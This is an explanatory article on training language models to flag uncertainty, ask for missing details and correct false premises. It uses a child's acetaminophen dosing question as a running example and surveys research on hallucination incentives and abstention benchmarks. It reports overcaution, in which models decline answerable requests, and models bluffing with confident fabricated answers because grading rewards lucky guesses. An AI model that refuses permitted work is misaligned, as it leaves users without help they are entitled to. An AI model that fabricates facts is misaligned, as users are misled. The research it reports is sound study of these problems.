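# Training language models to flag uncertainty, ask for clarification and correct false premises

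## What a model should do when a request cannot be answered as it stands

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, tend to reply fluently even when a request leaves out information they need or they do not know the relevant fact. In those cases, they may state a plausible falsehood or invent the missing detail without any sign of doubt, which most people call hallucination. Researchers and AI companies have developed ways to train models to say how sure they are, ask for missing information, correct a mistaken assumption or decline to answer. Such training can go too far and make a model hesitate over questions it could have answered correctly.

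A model may fabricate an answer because it lacks knowledge or because the request is defective. Nobody could answer a defective request well as it stands, because something in it is missing, ambiguous, false, outdated or contradictory.

### One question in seven versions

According to MedlinePlus, a US government health site, the correct dose of acetaminophen (paracetamol) for a feverish child depends on the child's weight and the strength of the product. A parent asking for the dose therefore needs to include both, as in "My three-year-old weighs 30 pounds. How much children's acetaminophen syrup, 160 mg per 5 mL, should I give her?" The answer is 5 mL, which Florida Health Finder's *Acetaminophen dosing for children* lists for any child of 24 to 35 pounds. Mayo Clinic's *Acetaminophen (Tylenol™, Feverall™) Dosage for Fever and Pain* (2022) allows a dose every four hours, at most five times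 in 24 hours.

Small changes to the request change what a good response looks like.

| Version | Poor response | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, as above | "Dosing depends on many factors. Please consult a doctor." | "5 mL. You can repeat it every four hours, up to five times in 24 hours." |
| Missing detail: no weight or age | "Give her 5 mL." | "How much does she weigh?" |
| Ambiguous: "She weighs 30", with no unit or age | "Give her 5 mL." | "Is that pounds or kilograms? The dose is 5 mL for 30 pounds but 12.5 mL for 30 kilograms." |
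| False premise: "Since there's no daily limit, can I give it every hour tonight?" | "Yes, 5 mL every hour until the fever breaks." | "No, there is a limit: one dose every four hours, and no more than five in 24 hours." |
| Once-true premise: "Infants' drops are 80 mg per 0.8 mL, so how much makes 160 mg?" | "1.6 mL." | "That is an older strength. Many makers now sell 160 mg per 5 mL, which would make it 5 mL. What is on your label?" |
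| Inconsistent facts: "She weighs 30 pounds (24 kilograms)" | "Give her 5 mL." | "Those don't match: 30 pounds is about 13.6 kilograms. Which figure is right?" |
| Sound question, answer unknown to the model: "Does this store-brand syrup contain sorbitol?" | "Yes, it contains sorbitol." | "I don't know that brand's ingredients. Children's Tylenol contains sorbitol, so yours may too, but check the label." |

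The poor responses are tempting because most of them would be right for someone. Many toddlers weigh about 30 pounds, but 30 kilograms is 66 pounds, and NDCList's *FDA Label for Childrens Tylenol* lists 12.5 mL for that weight, two and a half times the dose for 30 pounds. In the inconsistent version, 24 kilograms is about 53 pounds, and the dose doubles to 10 mL.

The premise was once true. Until 2011, stores sold infants' acetaminophen only in concentrated form, at 80 mg per 0.8 mL or 80 mg per mL, according to *Questions and Answers* from the FDA, the US drug regulator. Many manufacturers then switched to the weaker children's strength, though the FDA did not require it. "1.6 mL" is correct arithmetic for the old drops, but from a new bottle it delivers about a third of the intended dose. Measuring the new volume from an old bottle is worse, because 5 mL of the strongest old drops contains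 500 mg. An archived FDA notice describes a 2011 report that confusion between the strengths had made infants seriously ill, and that some had died of liver failure.

### A defect in the request, or a gap in the model's knowledge

The sorbitol question is well formed and its answer is on a label somewhere, but the model either never learned it or cannot recall it. "How much should I give her?" cannot be answered without the child's weight, which no amount of medical knowledge would supply. In practice, the two problems can be told apart by what would fix them. A web search can fill a gap in knowledge, but a defect in the request usually needs the user to supply the weight, choose between two figures or drop a mistaken belief.

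The two problems also call on different abilities. A model can discover that a weight is missing by reading the request carefully, but it cannot tell from the wording of a sound question whether it knows the answer. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), a public document on how the company's models should behave, illustrates this with MD5 hashes, fixed-length codes that a computer calculates from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears in so many programming tutorials that a model may well have memorised it, and if so, the model should simply give it. For "gremlin", the document recommends that the model admit doubt and point to a tool that computes hashes. Because the two questions have the same form, the model can choose the right response only by estimating its own reliability.

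Handling a false premise requires both abilities at once, because a model can correct a mistake only if it has learned the correct fact. If most of its training text predated the change in infants' acetaminophen, it would not detect the false premise in the question about drops.

Researchers sort all this in different ways. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, a collection of 20 test sets, distinguished six kinds of question on which a model should hold back:

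- the answer is unknown to anyone;
- the question rests on a false premise;
- the answer may have changed since the model's training ("stale");
- the answer depends on personal opinion or experience;
- the background given lacks a key fact;
- the user's intention is unclear.

They acknowledge that the kinds overlap and don't cover every case. Their "stale" kind refers to outdated knowledge in the model, which is a knowledge gap, so it doesn't describe the parent's request, which contains an outdated belief about infants' drops. Their example of a missing fact is also a dosing question, in which a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and the owner doesn't give the dog's weight.

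*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) covers only requests whose meaning is clear but that cannot be answered because they lack a condition, rest on a false premise, contain a contradiction or depend on a fact nobody knows. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) covers requests that lack details and requests in which the user confidently asserts something wrong.

*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) makes the more ambitious proposal that models fail to hold back because they answer a different question from the one the user asked, and it explicitly rejects a knowledge gap as the explanation. This fits most of the acetaminophen cases well. "Give her 5 mL" is a correct answer to a question about a 30-pound child, which the model has silently substituted for the user's actual question. The proposal fits the sorbitol case poorly, because there the model answers exactly what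 the parent asked but makes up the fact. Both problems seem to be real, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

### Five behaviours

The good responses in the table draw on five behaviours, often in combination.

**Stating confidence** means saying, along with the answer, how likely it is to be right, either as a number ("80%") or in a phrase ("I think"). A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80 of every 100 answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. In its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it has, and condemns deliberately vague answers given only to avoid controversy. OpenAI prefers everyday phrases to percentages unless someone asks for numbers.

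**Marking what is inferred** means distinguishing what the model has grounds to assert from what it has worked out or assumed. Had the parent written "She's three and weighs 30", a model could reasonably take the figure as pounds, since 30 kilograms falls in the 60–71 pound range, which the Tylenol label pairs with children of nine or ten. A good response would give 5 mL and mention the assumption. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks why one company wants to buy another. The recommended response presents what reports suggest, adds a possible motive and labels it as such, and notes that neither company has confirmed anything. A response fails if it states the motive as fact or says only that everything is speculation.

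**Abstaining** means declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". Researchers often use the word more broadly. Kirichenko and colleagues count any response that doesn't answer directly, including one that adds caveats or explains why the question can't be answered. Under that definition, two models with the same abstention score may behave quite differently.

**Asking** means posing a clarifying question whose answer would change what the model should say or do. This takes up the user's time, and OpenAI tells its models to weigh that against the consequences of a wrong assumption. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should list those in Rochester, New York, and offer to switch if the user meant another Rochester. When a request for the Giants' roster gives no hint of the sport, the model should ask which team the user means or cover each one.

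**Correcting** means telling the user that an assumption in their request is false or out of date and then, where possible, answering the question they would have asked if they had known.

For ordinary factual questions, OpenAI ranks a confident right answer best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a confident wrong one. This ranking explains why a model should answer the complete acetaminophen request with a plain "5 mL", and why giving no answer is better than guessing wrong. The ranking is less useful for a defective request, where no direct answer is right, because it omits the useful responses, which are asking for clarification and correcting the false premise.

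### Why "I don't know" can be a poor response

Suppose the parent who believes there is no daily limit asks about hourly doses, and the model replies that it does not know. This reply may be honest, and it is better than "yes", but it does not correct the dangerous belief, and it implies that a better-informed source might approve hourly dosing.

Some grading rules do not distinguish correcting a false premise from refusing to answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) uses the example "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" Its rules accept either "Leopards don't have wings" or a bare refusal to help. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the same rule for false premises. A model could earn full marks under this rule without ever telling a user what was wrong. OpenAI has since clarified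 how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, in an August 2026 update to the Model Spec recorded in its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

When a request is missing a detail, a model that simply refuses misses the chance to ask for it. OpenAI describes a user who sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. It counts both "It looks like ibuprofen" and "I can't answer that" as violations. It recommends explaining that the label is hard to read and asking for the name of the medicine.

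When a model declines to answer, it should also correctly identify the obstacle. Liang and colleagues give the example of a problem that asks for *x*² + *y*, where *x* is a positive number satisfying cos(arctan *x*) = *x*. This condition fixes *x*² at (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618, but the problem never defines *y*. One response invents a value for *y* and gives a final answer. Another declines, then asks about something irrelevant. Only a response that points out that *y* is undefined lets the user fix the problem.

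### How training shapes these behaviours

A model first learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. This stage, called pretraining, gives it most of its factual knowledge. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably behave as an assistant.

Next, in supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses written by people or other models. A developer who wants it to ask about a missing weight can include examples that do so. In preference training, a person or a model compares two or more responses to the same request, and the model being trained shifts towards the preferred ones. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model on pairs of compared responses without first building a separate model to score them.

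In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a question, the attempt is given a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. When the reward comes from an automatic check, such as a comparison with a known solution, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Developers use it heavily for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. If the check gives credit only for a correct final answer, the model gets full marks for a lucky guess but none for admitting that it doesn't know.

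Many of the experiments on abstaining and asking use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same question with one another. Suppose a model makes four attempts at the dosing question with no weight in it. Three invent a weight and score 0, and one asks for the weight and scores 1. GRPO turns each score *r* into an advantage by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation:

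*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation

The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the attempt in which the model asked gets an advantage of roughly +1.7 and each of the others gets −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to ask and less likely to invent a weight, with limits on how far it can move in one update and how far it can drift from its starting point. If the model had invented a weight in all four attempts, every advantage would be zero and it would learn nothing from the question. Reinforcement learning of this kind can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows sometimes. Liang and colleagues therefore begin with supervised fine-tuning on about 4,600 examples, which teaches the model the format of an abstention and gives it some practice in naming what is missing.

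A program can check whether a number matches, but it can hardly check whether a clarifying question was the right one, so researchers use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's responses. Judges make mistakes. The one that Kirichenko and colleagues used to detect abstention was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample. When a judge supplies the reward, its mistakes affect what the trained model learns.

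Training a model to ask questions also requires someone to answer them. A simulated user is a language model that fills this role, revealing hidden details when asked. Zhao and colleagues took a medical question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain, and cut it down to "a patient" with chest pain. The simulated user keeps a list of the missing details, including his age, his medical history and the details of his heart trace. If the model asks about his medical history, the simulated user reveals only that. The exchange continues until the model commits to an answer or runs out of turns. In their set-up, one model plays both user and judge. It always has the missing detail, whereas a real user may not, such as a parent with no scales at home to weigh a child.

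## Why ordinary training and grading favour a confident answer

When a model invents a weight for a feverish child, it is often doing what its training and testing rewarded. The best-known account comes from three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued that pretraining makes some confident fabrication almost unavoidable, and that the usual way of grading models then discourages developers from removing it. They revised the argument for *Nature* and added an experiment in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Other researchers have found similar pressures in human ratings and in reinforcement learning on problems that always have an answer.

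### Facts that appear only once

The 2025 paper opens with a question about its first author's birthday. The prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it. In three attempts, the open model DeepSeek-V3 gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Pretraining teaches spelling and grammar well because both follow patterns that recur throughout the training text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never read someone's birthday cannot work it out. But it has learned from reading about other people's birthdays that sentences about them tend to contain a date.

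To turn this into a proof, Kalai and colleagues compared writing valid statements with a task that looks easier, judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can double as a judge if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. If that judge is often wrong, the model must often write errors too. Leaving out some correction terms:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging

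Half the statements in the judging task are valid and half are false, so a judge that has learned nothing about a topic is wrong about half the time. Doubling this rate gives an error rate near 100% on the topic.

The remaining step, estimating how many facts the model never saw, uses a method from Alan Turing. In a random sample, the share of items that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind would be new to the model. A pretrained model imitates its training text, so it states dates for these people about as often as the text would. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about capital cities, which the training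 text mentions repeatedly.

The number of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how many are missing from it, but the model need not get those particular facts wrong. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a hypothetical model that memorises every fact it reads, even once, and still errs at about the same rate because of the facts it never read.

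This result doesn't explain every fabrication. Models are notorious for inventing references, even though books and articles usually get many mentions. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. The result also applies only to pretrained models whose probabilities match their training text, so it doesn't mean that a finished assistant must fabricate. A system could avoid fabrication by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and saying "I don't know" to everything else. Later training can move a model closer to this behaviour, so the argument needs a second half to explain why fabrication survives that training.

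### When a guess beats "I don't know"

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know" or a clarifying question. An answer with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average, so answering scores higher on average than abstaining or asking whenever *p* is above zero. This is still true for a model that can search the web, if the search finds nothing useful.

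A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong one lose λ points and an abstention earn 0. The expected score from answering is then

*p* − λ(1 − *p*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than

*t* = λ / (1 + λ)

Answering scores better than abstaining when the probability of being right is above *t*, the confidence threshold. With a penalty of 3, *t* is 0.75.

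| Probability of being right | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score with a penalty of 3 | Best response under the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 | Answer |

A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 0.5, and a penalty of 9 puts it at 0.9. The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2. Its formula, λ = *t*/(1 − *t*), gives 3, which the *Nature* version uses. A penalty of 2 would set the threshold at two-thirds.

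Giving partial credit for abstaining has the same effect. If a wrong answer scores 0 and an abstention scores 0.75, a model should again answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. The *Nature* version mostly describes the rule this way because it is easier to understand.

Statisticians have studied such scoring rules since at least 1970, and the American SAT once penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that test designers should state the scoring rule in the question (an "open rubric"), and should do so in the main tests that developers already use. The right penalty depends on the situation, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift. A model cannot account for the intended penalty unless the question includes it.

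### What the main tests reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) from popular leaderboards in mid-2025. The benchmarks included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software problems. Nine graded responses as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

The exception was WildBench, in which a judge model marks replies to real users out of 10. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations, so a confident wrong answer may still score higher than admitting uncertainty. Separate hallucination tests exist, but OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that adding more will not help much while the main scoreboards reward lucky guesses.

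A test designed to reward restraint can end up rewarding guesses. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They graded each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and hoped that models would not attempt questions they were unsure about. But developers often report only the share of correct answers.

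On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of questions right and 76.8% wrong, while its GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. By accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, although it made nearly four times as many errors. With a penalty of 1 point per error, o4-mini would score about −56 points per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5. GPT-5-mini did not know less than o4-mini, since it got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2% when the prompt told both models always to guess.

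### An experiment with stated penalties

The *Nature* experiment tested whether changing the scoring would make a remedy for fabrication look worthwhile. It used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The remedy was a consistency check. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't.

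The researchers first asked the questions with no scoring rule, then added an instruction to each one. For a threshold of 0.75, they told the model that abstaining would score 75% and that it should abstain if its chance of being correct was below 75%. They used thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | The same with the check | Score, penalty of 1 stated | The same with the check |
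|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised every model's score under the penalty, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. Announcing the penalty in the prompt also helped without the check. Grok 4 scored 0.22 when the prompt announced a penalty of 1, while its answers to the plain questions would have scored 0.02 under the same penalty.

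Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy was 37% with no rule stated and 46% when it was told always to guess. Its caution had therefore lowered its accuracy, the usual measure, by nine percentage points.

Kalai and colleagues offer only weak evidence from their zero-penalty test for the conclusion that open rubrics remove the conflict between accuracy and restraint. They report that the check also helped when the stated penalty was zero, but abstaining made no sense in that case, so they used a different check, in which the model picked the better of its two answers. Accuracy rose by one or two points, which suggests that a second look helps a model choose an answer but doesn't establish that a model can abstain without losing accuracy.

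At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. They generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough to avoid these negative scores.

Smaller models may not respond to the threshold at all. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using the same instructions. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

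To test whether the models had failed because they could not estimate their chances of being right, Moon also told them the probability that an answer was correct and asked whether to give that answer. They still barely responded to the threshold, scoring about 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means following it exactly. A prompt that sharply increases abstention may therefore only be reminding the model that it is allowed to abstain.

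Larger penalties don't necessarily solve this. In its "penalty-blind" study, *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models with prompts that deducted up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. A later section covers using such penalties as a reward during training.

### Raters who prefer confidence

Preference training shapes a model more directly than benchmarks do, since benchmarks influence which models developers build and release. In one common form, developers use human choices between responses to train a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a response, and then train the assistant to earn high scores from it. If people dislike expressions of doubt, the reward model learns to give them lower scores, and the assistant learns to avoid them.

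Several studies suggest that human raters and reward models favour confident answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) summarises work by Zhou and colleagues, who found that human raters in preference datasets were biased against expressions of uncertainty. Hosking and colleagues found that people were less likely to notice factual errors in more assertive text, so a confident tone can also keep raters from marking down a wrong answer. Leng and colleagues found that reward models scored the same response higher when it stated higher confidence.

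Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured how hedging affects the scores given by five reward models, including one that led a public leaderboard. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some right and wrong answers to questions in maths, general knowledge and reasoning. A good reward model should score a plain right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. OpenAI ranks factual answers in nearly the same order.

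All five reward models scored the plain wrong answer higher than the hedged wrong answer. Hedging a right answer also made them less likely to score it above a wrong one, and their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. The second result is more damaging because it means a model can get less reward for giving a right answer and being honest about its doubt than for giving a confident wrong answer.

The bias seems fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues found a direction in the reward models' internal activity that corresponded to hedging, and removed it. The reward models then scored plain answers higher on questions where they could already tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and hedged answers higher where they could not. This suggests that the models had some information about their own reliability, which the bias against hedging had been masking.

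*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and judge models favoured vague answers more than people did. A vague answer can sound authoritative while saying little that a reader could check. Preference training might therefore discourage "I'm not sure" while encouraging evasive generalities.

Clarifying questions are at a further disadvantage because raters usually compare possible next replies without seeing how the conversation would continue. A question looks incomplete beside a full answer, and its value appears only after the user has replied. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculated that this leads raters to prefer answers that presume what the user meant, but they did not measure the effect.

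The researchers tested an alternative in which a simulated user answers the model's clarifying question and the preference depends on the model's final answer. Across three base models, this scored 4 to 5% higher than standard labels on a measure of how well the answers matched what different users wanted. The result fits their explanation, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't show how human raters judge clarifying questions.

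### Practice on problems that always have an answer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards often uses the same right-or-wrong grading during training, on problems that all have a solution, so the threshold is again zero.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how this affects the rate at which models decline to answer. They trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 competition maths problems. They then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions, two mathematical and one factual.

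Refusals fell after training for all four models, which were not especially cautious to begin with. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. After training, the models' refusal rates on the three test sets ranged from 0 to 16%, and most were below 10%. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models, too, often gave definite answers to questions they should have queried, and that larger models were no better at abstaining.

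To repair the damage, Shi and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to turn solvable problems into unanswerable ones. They called the result Synthetic Unanswerable Math, or SUM. The changes took five forms:

- deleting a key fact;
- making a key fact ambiguous;
- adding an unrealistic condition;
- asking about something the problem never mentions;
- removing the question itself.

In one problem, someone erases a number from a set of consecutive positive integers on a blackboard, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. In the original, the numbers start at 1, so the erased number is 7. Without that detail, the model with ordinary training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. Erasing 37 from the numbers 27 to 44 does give the right average, but so does erasing 7 from the numbers 1 to 69. The model reasoned correctly from a condition it had made up, like the assistant that assumes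 a child weighs 30 pounds.

In the new training mix, unanswerable versions replaced 10% of the problems. The model earned 1 point for correctly answering a solvable problem or replying "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. Every question included permission to reply "I don't know".

After training on this mix, Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on the SUM test set was 73%, compared with 1% after ordinary training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's was 75%, compared with 0%. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, reached only 1% and didn't learn to decline until about 30% of the problems in the mix were unanswerable.

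The loss of accuracy varied. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy was the same on one set of competition problems, but 85% instead of 90% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 50% instead of 57% on a small set from a 2023 competition. The smallest model lost ten points on that 2023 set and learned almost nothing about when to decline. Accuracy fell further when more of the training problems were unanswerable. When half were, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems was about 45%, compared with 55% when none were.

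Although Shi and colleagues trained models only on mathematical problems, they also found large gains on factual questions. After their training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as "where are all aliens located?", compared with 9% after ordinary training. They took this as evidence that the model had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge.

The data don't fully support that conclusion, because all the answerable questions in their tests were mathematical. A model that had begun to decline nearly every factual question would have produced the same result. The training data may also have encouraged needless refusals. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the problems o3-mini had rewritten and found that about 13% failed to meet the standard. Some of these may still have had an answer, in which case the reward would have taught the model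 to decline problems it could solve.

### Does grading cause bluffing, or only preserve it?

Kalai and colleagues argue that models start fabricating facts, such as people's birthdays, because of pretraining, and that grading explains only why they continue.

Even the claim about persistence rests partly on inference. Developers use benchmark scores to choose data, methods and models, so the scores plausibly affect behaviour. But the *Nature* experiment trained no models and did not observe developers' decisions. It showed that accuracy would make one remedy look bad, which establishes the incentive but not how strongly it influences developers. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it declined 63% of SimpleQA questions and scored below o4-mini on accuracy as a result, which suggests that developers can resist the incentive.

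Shi and colleagues provide more direct evidence because their experiment made the reward part of training. Refusals fell when abstaining never earned a reward, and rose sharply in three of the four models when it sometimes did. This is good evidence that right-or-wrong rewards can make bluffing worse, at least in small models.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive account. They argue that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, learns only which words go together and cannot detect when it lacks a fact, so rewards can change the style of its guesses but not their cause. They propose an external program that checks claims against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain if a claim fails. They report that it prevented all false answers in their tests, but it can help only where someone has built a suitable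 store.

They largely overlook the pretraining half of the argument they are rebutting, which also holds that a pretrained model will fabricate. The two sides actually disagree about whether a model has any usable information about its own reliability. If it has none, rewarding abstention would only teach it to decline at random or in response to superficial cues.

Some evidence suggests that a pretrained model can estimate its own reliability well, at least on multiple-choice questions, and that later training makes the estimate worse. The 2025 paper reproduces a chart of GPT-4's performance on such questions. The pretrained model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning.

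*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes a position between the two, arguing that theoretical limits and flawed data guarantee some fabrication and that grading and reward models increase it. This view fits the evidence better than either strong claim. If it is right, better incentives could reduce fabrication substantially but could not supply facts the model never learned.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. Real users rarely say how confident they want a model to be, so a model that behaves well under a stated rule may not do so in ordinary conversations. Their three categories (right, wrong and abstain) also leave out hedged answers and clarifying questions. And their theory does not cover requests whose meaning depends on something the user hasn't said. If someone asks about phones and means landlines, an answer about mobile phones does not count as an error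 in their framework. The theory therefore explains guesses about facts, such as a syrup's ingredients, better than guesses about details the user left out, such as a child's weight.

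## Measuring the starting point: does the model miss the problem, or notice it and answer anyway?

Before training a model to bluff less, a developer needs to know how often it bluffs and why. A model might invent a child's weight because it didn't notice the weight was missing, or it might notice and answer anyway. Practice at speaking up could help only in the second case.

### Six measures on 200 requests

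Suppose a developer tests three versions of a model on 100 sound requests, each with one right answer, and 100 defective ones. These invented results compare the three versions.

| Requests | Response | Answers everything | Refuses everything | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Right answer | 70 | 0 | 64 |
| Sound | Wrong answer | 30 | 0 | 16 |
| Sound | Declines | 0 | 100 | 15 |
| Sound | Asks a question | 0 | 0 | 5 |
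| Defective | Answers as if nothing were wrong | 90 | 0 | 25 |
| Defective | Withholds an answer and names the defect | 8 | 0 | 60 |
| Defective | Withholds an answer without naming the defect | 2 | 100 | 15 |

To find out what the cautious versions could have answered, the developer repeats the sound requests with an instruction to always guess. Suppose every version then gets 70 right. For the selective version, these include 4 of the 15 requests it had declined and 2 of the 5 where it had asked a question.

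| Measure | What it counts | Answers everything | Refuses everything | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Sound requests that the model answers | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | Right answers as a share of its answers to sound requests | 70% | None attempted | 80% |
| Over-abstention | Sound requests that it declines but could have answered correctly | 0% | 70% | 4% |
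| Needless questions | Sound requests that it meets with a question | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Abstention on defective requests | Defective requests that it does not answer as they stand | 10% | 100% | 75% |
| Naming the right defect | Defective requests where it identifies the problem | 8% | 0% | 60% |

A model that refuses every question looks perfect on the defective half, unless the developer also checks whether it named the defect. It gives none of the 120 bad answers that the first version gave. The sound half shows that it is useless, because it refuses those questions too.

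A combined score can hide this. Kirichenko and colleagues report recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, and precision, the share of its abstentions that were warranted. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The selective version has a recall of 75% and a precision of 79% (75 of its 95 withheld answers), so its F1 is 0.77. Refusing everything gives a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 0.67, only 0.10 lower. F1 does not count right answers, so developers also need to report accuracy and coverage. For the same reason, *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) recommends reading the scores on answerable and unanswerable questions together.

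Real models show similar patterns. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested Trust-Align 3B, a small model with extra training in abstention, on 1,000 questions. It answered 22.7% correctly, compared with 49.1% for the model it started from. On the questions each model attempted, accuracy was almost the same, at 52.2% and 50.3%. The training had mostly made the model answer less often, including on questions that other models got right. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) tested how models use supplied documents. Claude Sonnet 4 caught every contradiction between sources but declined to answer 26% of the answerable tasks, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5.

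### Scores before any special training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) gives a baseline for 20 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Recall was nearly perfect on one set of questions that nobody can answer, but close to zero on a medical set with missing details. The UK government's Inspect project has a ready-made program for running the tests on other models.

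Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, tried newer models on one set of questions from each of the six categories.

| Recall on | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown answers | 100% | 96% | 83% |
| Unclear intentions | 100% | 84% | 96% |
| Missing details | 62% | 68% | 62% |
| False premises | 56% | 59% | 67% |
| Outdated knowledge | 73% | 36% | 20% |
| Matters of opinion | 86% | 93% | 100% |

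The percentages appear to come from at most a few dozen questions per set, so small differences mean little. The low scores for outdated knowledge may also be partly unfair, because newer models may have learned the answers that changed after older models were trained. But the scores for missing details and false premises suggest that leading models still had a serious problem in late 2025. A later section covers models now in use.

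Training models to reason seems to make the problem worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary assistants they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they abstained less even on maths and science, the subjects their training emphasised. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate, but it abstained as often as before or less.

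They also tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention generally improved during supervised fine-tuning and preference training, then fell after RLVR. The exception was requests with missing details, where recall dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that the training examples included too few such requests.

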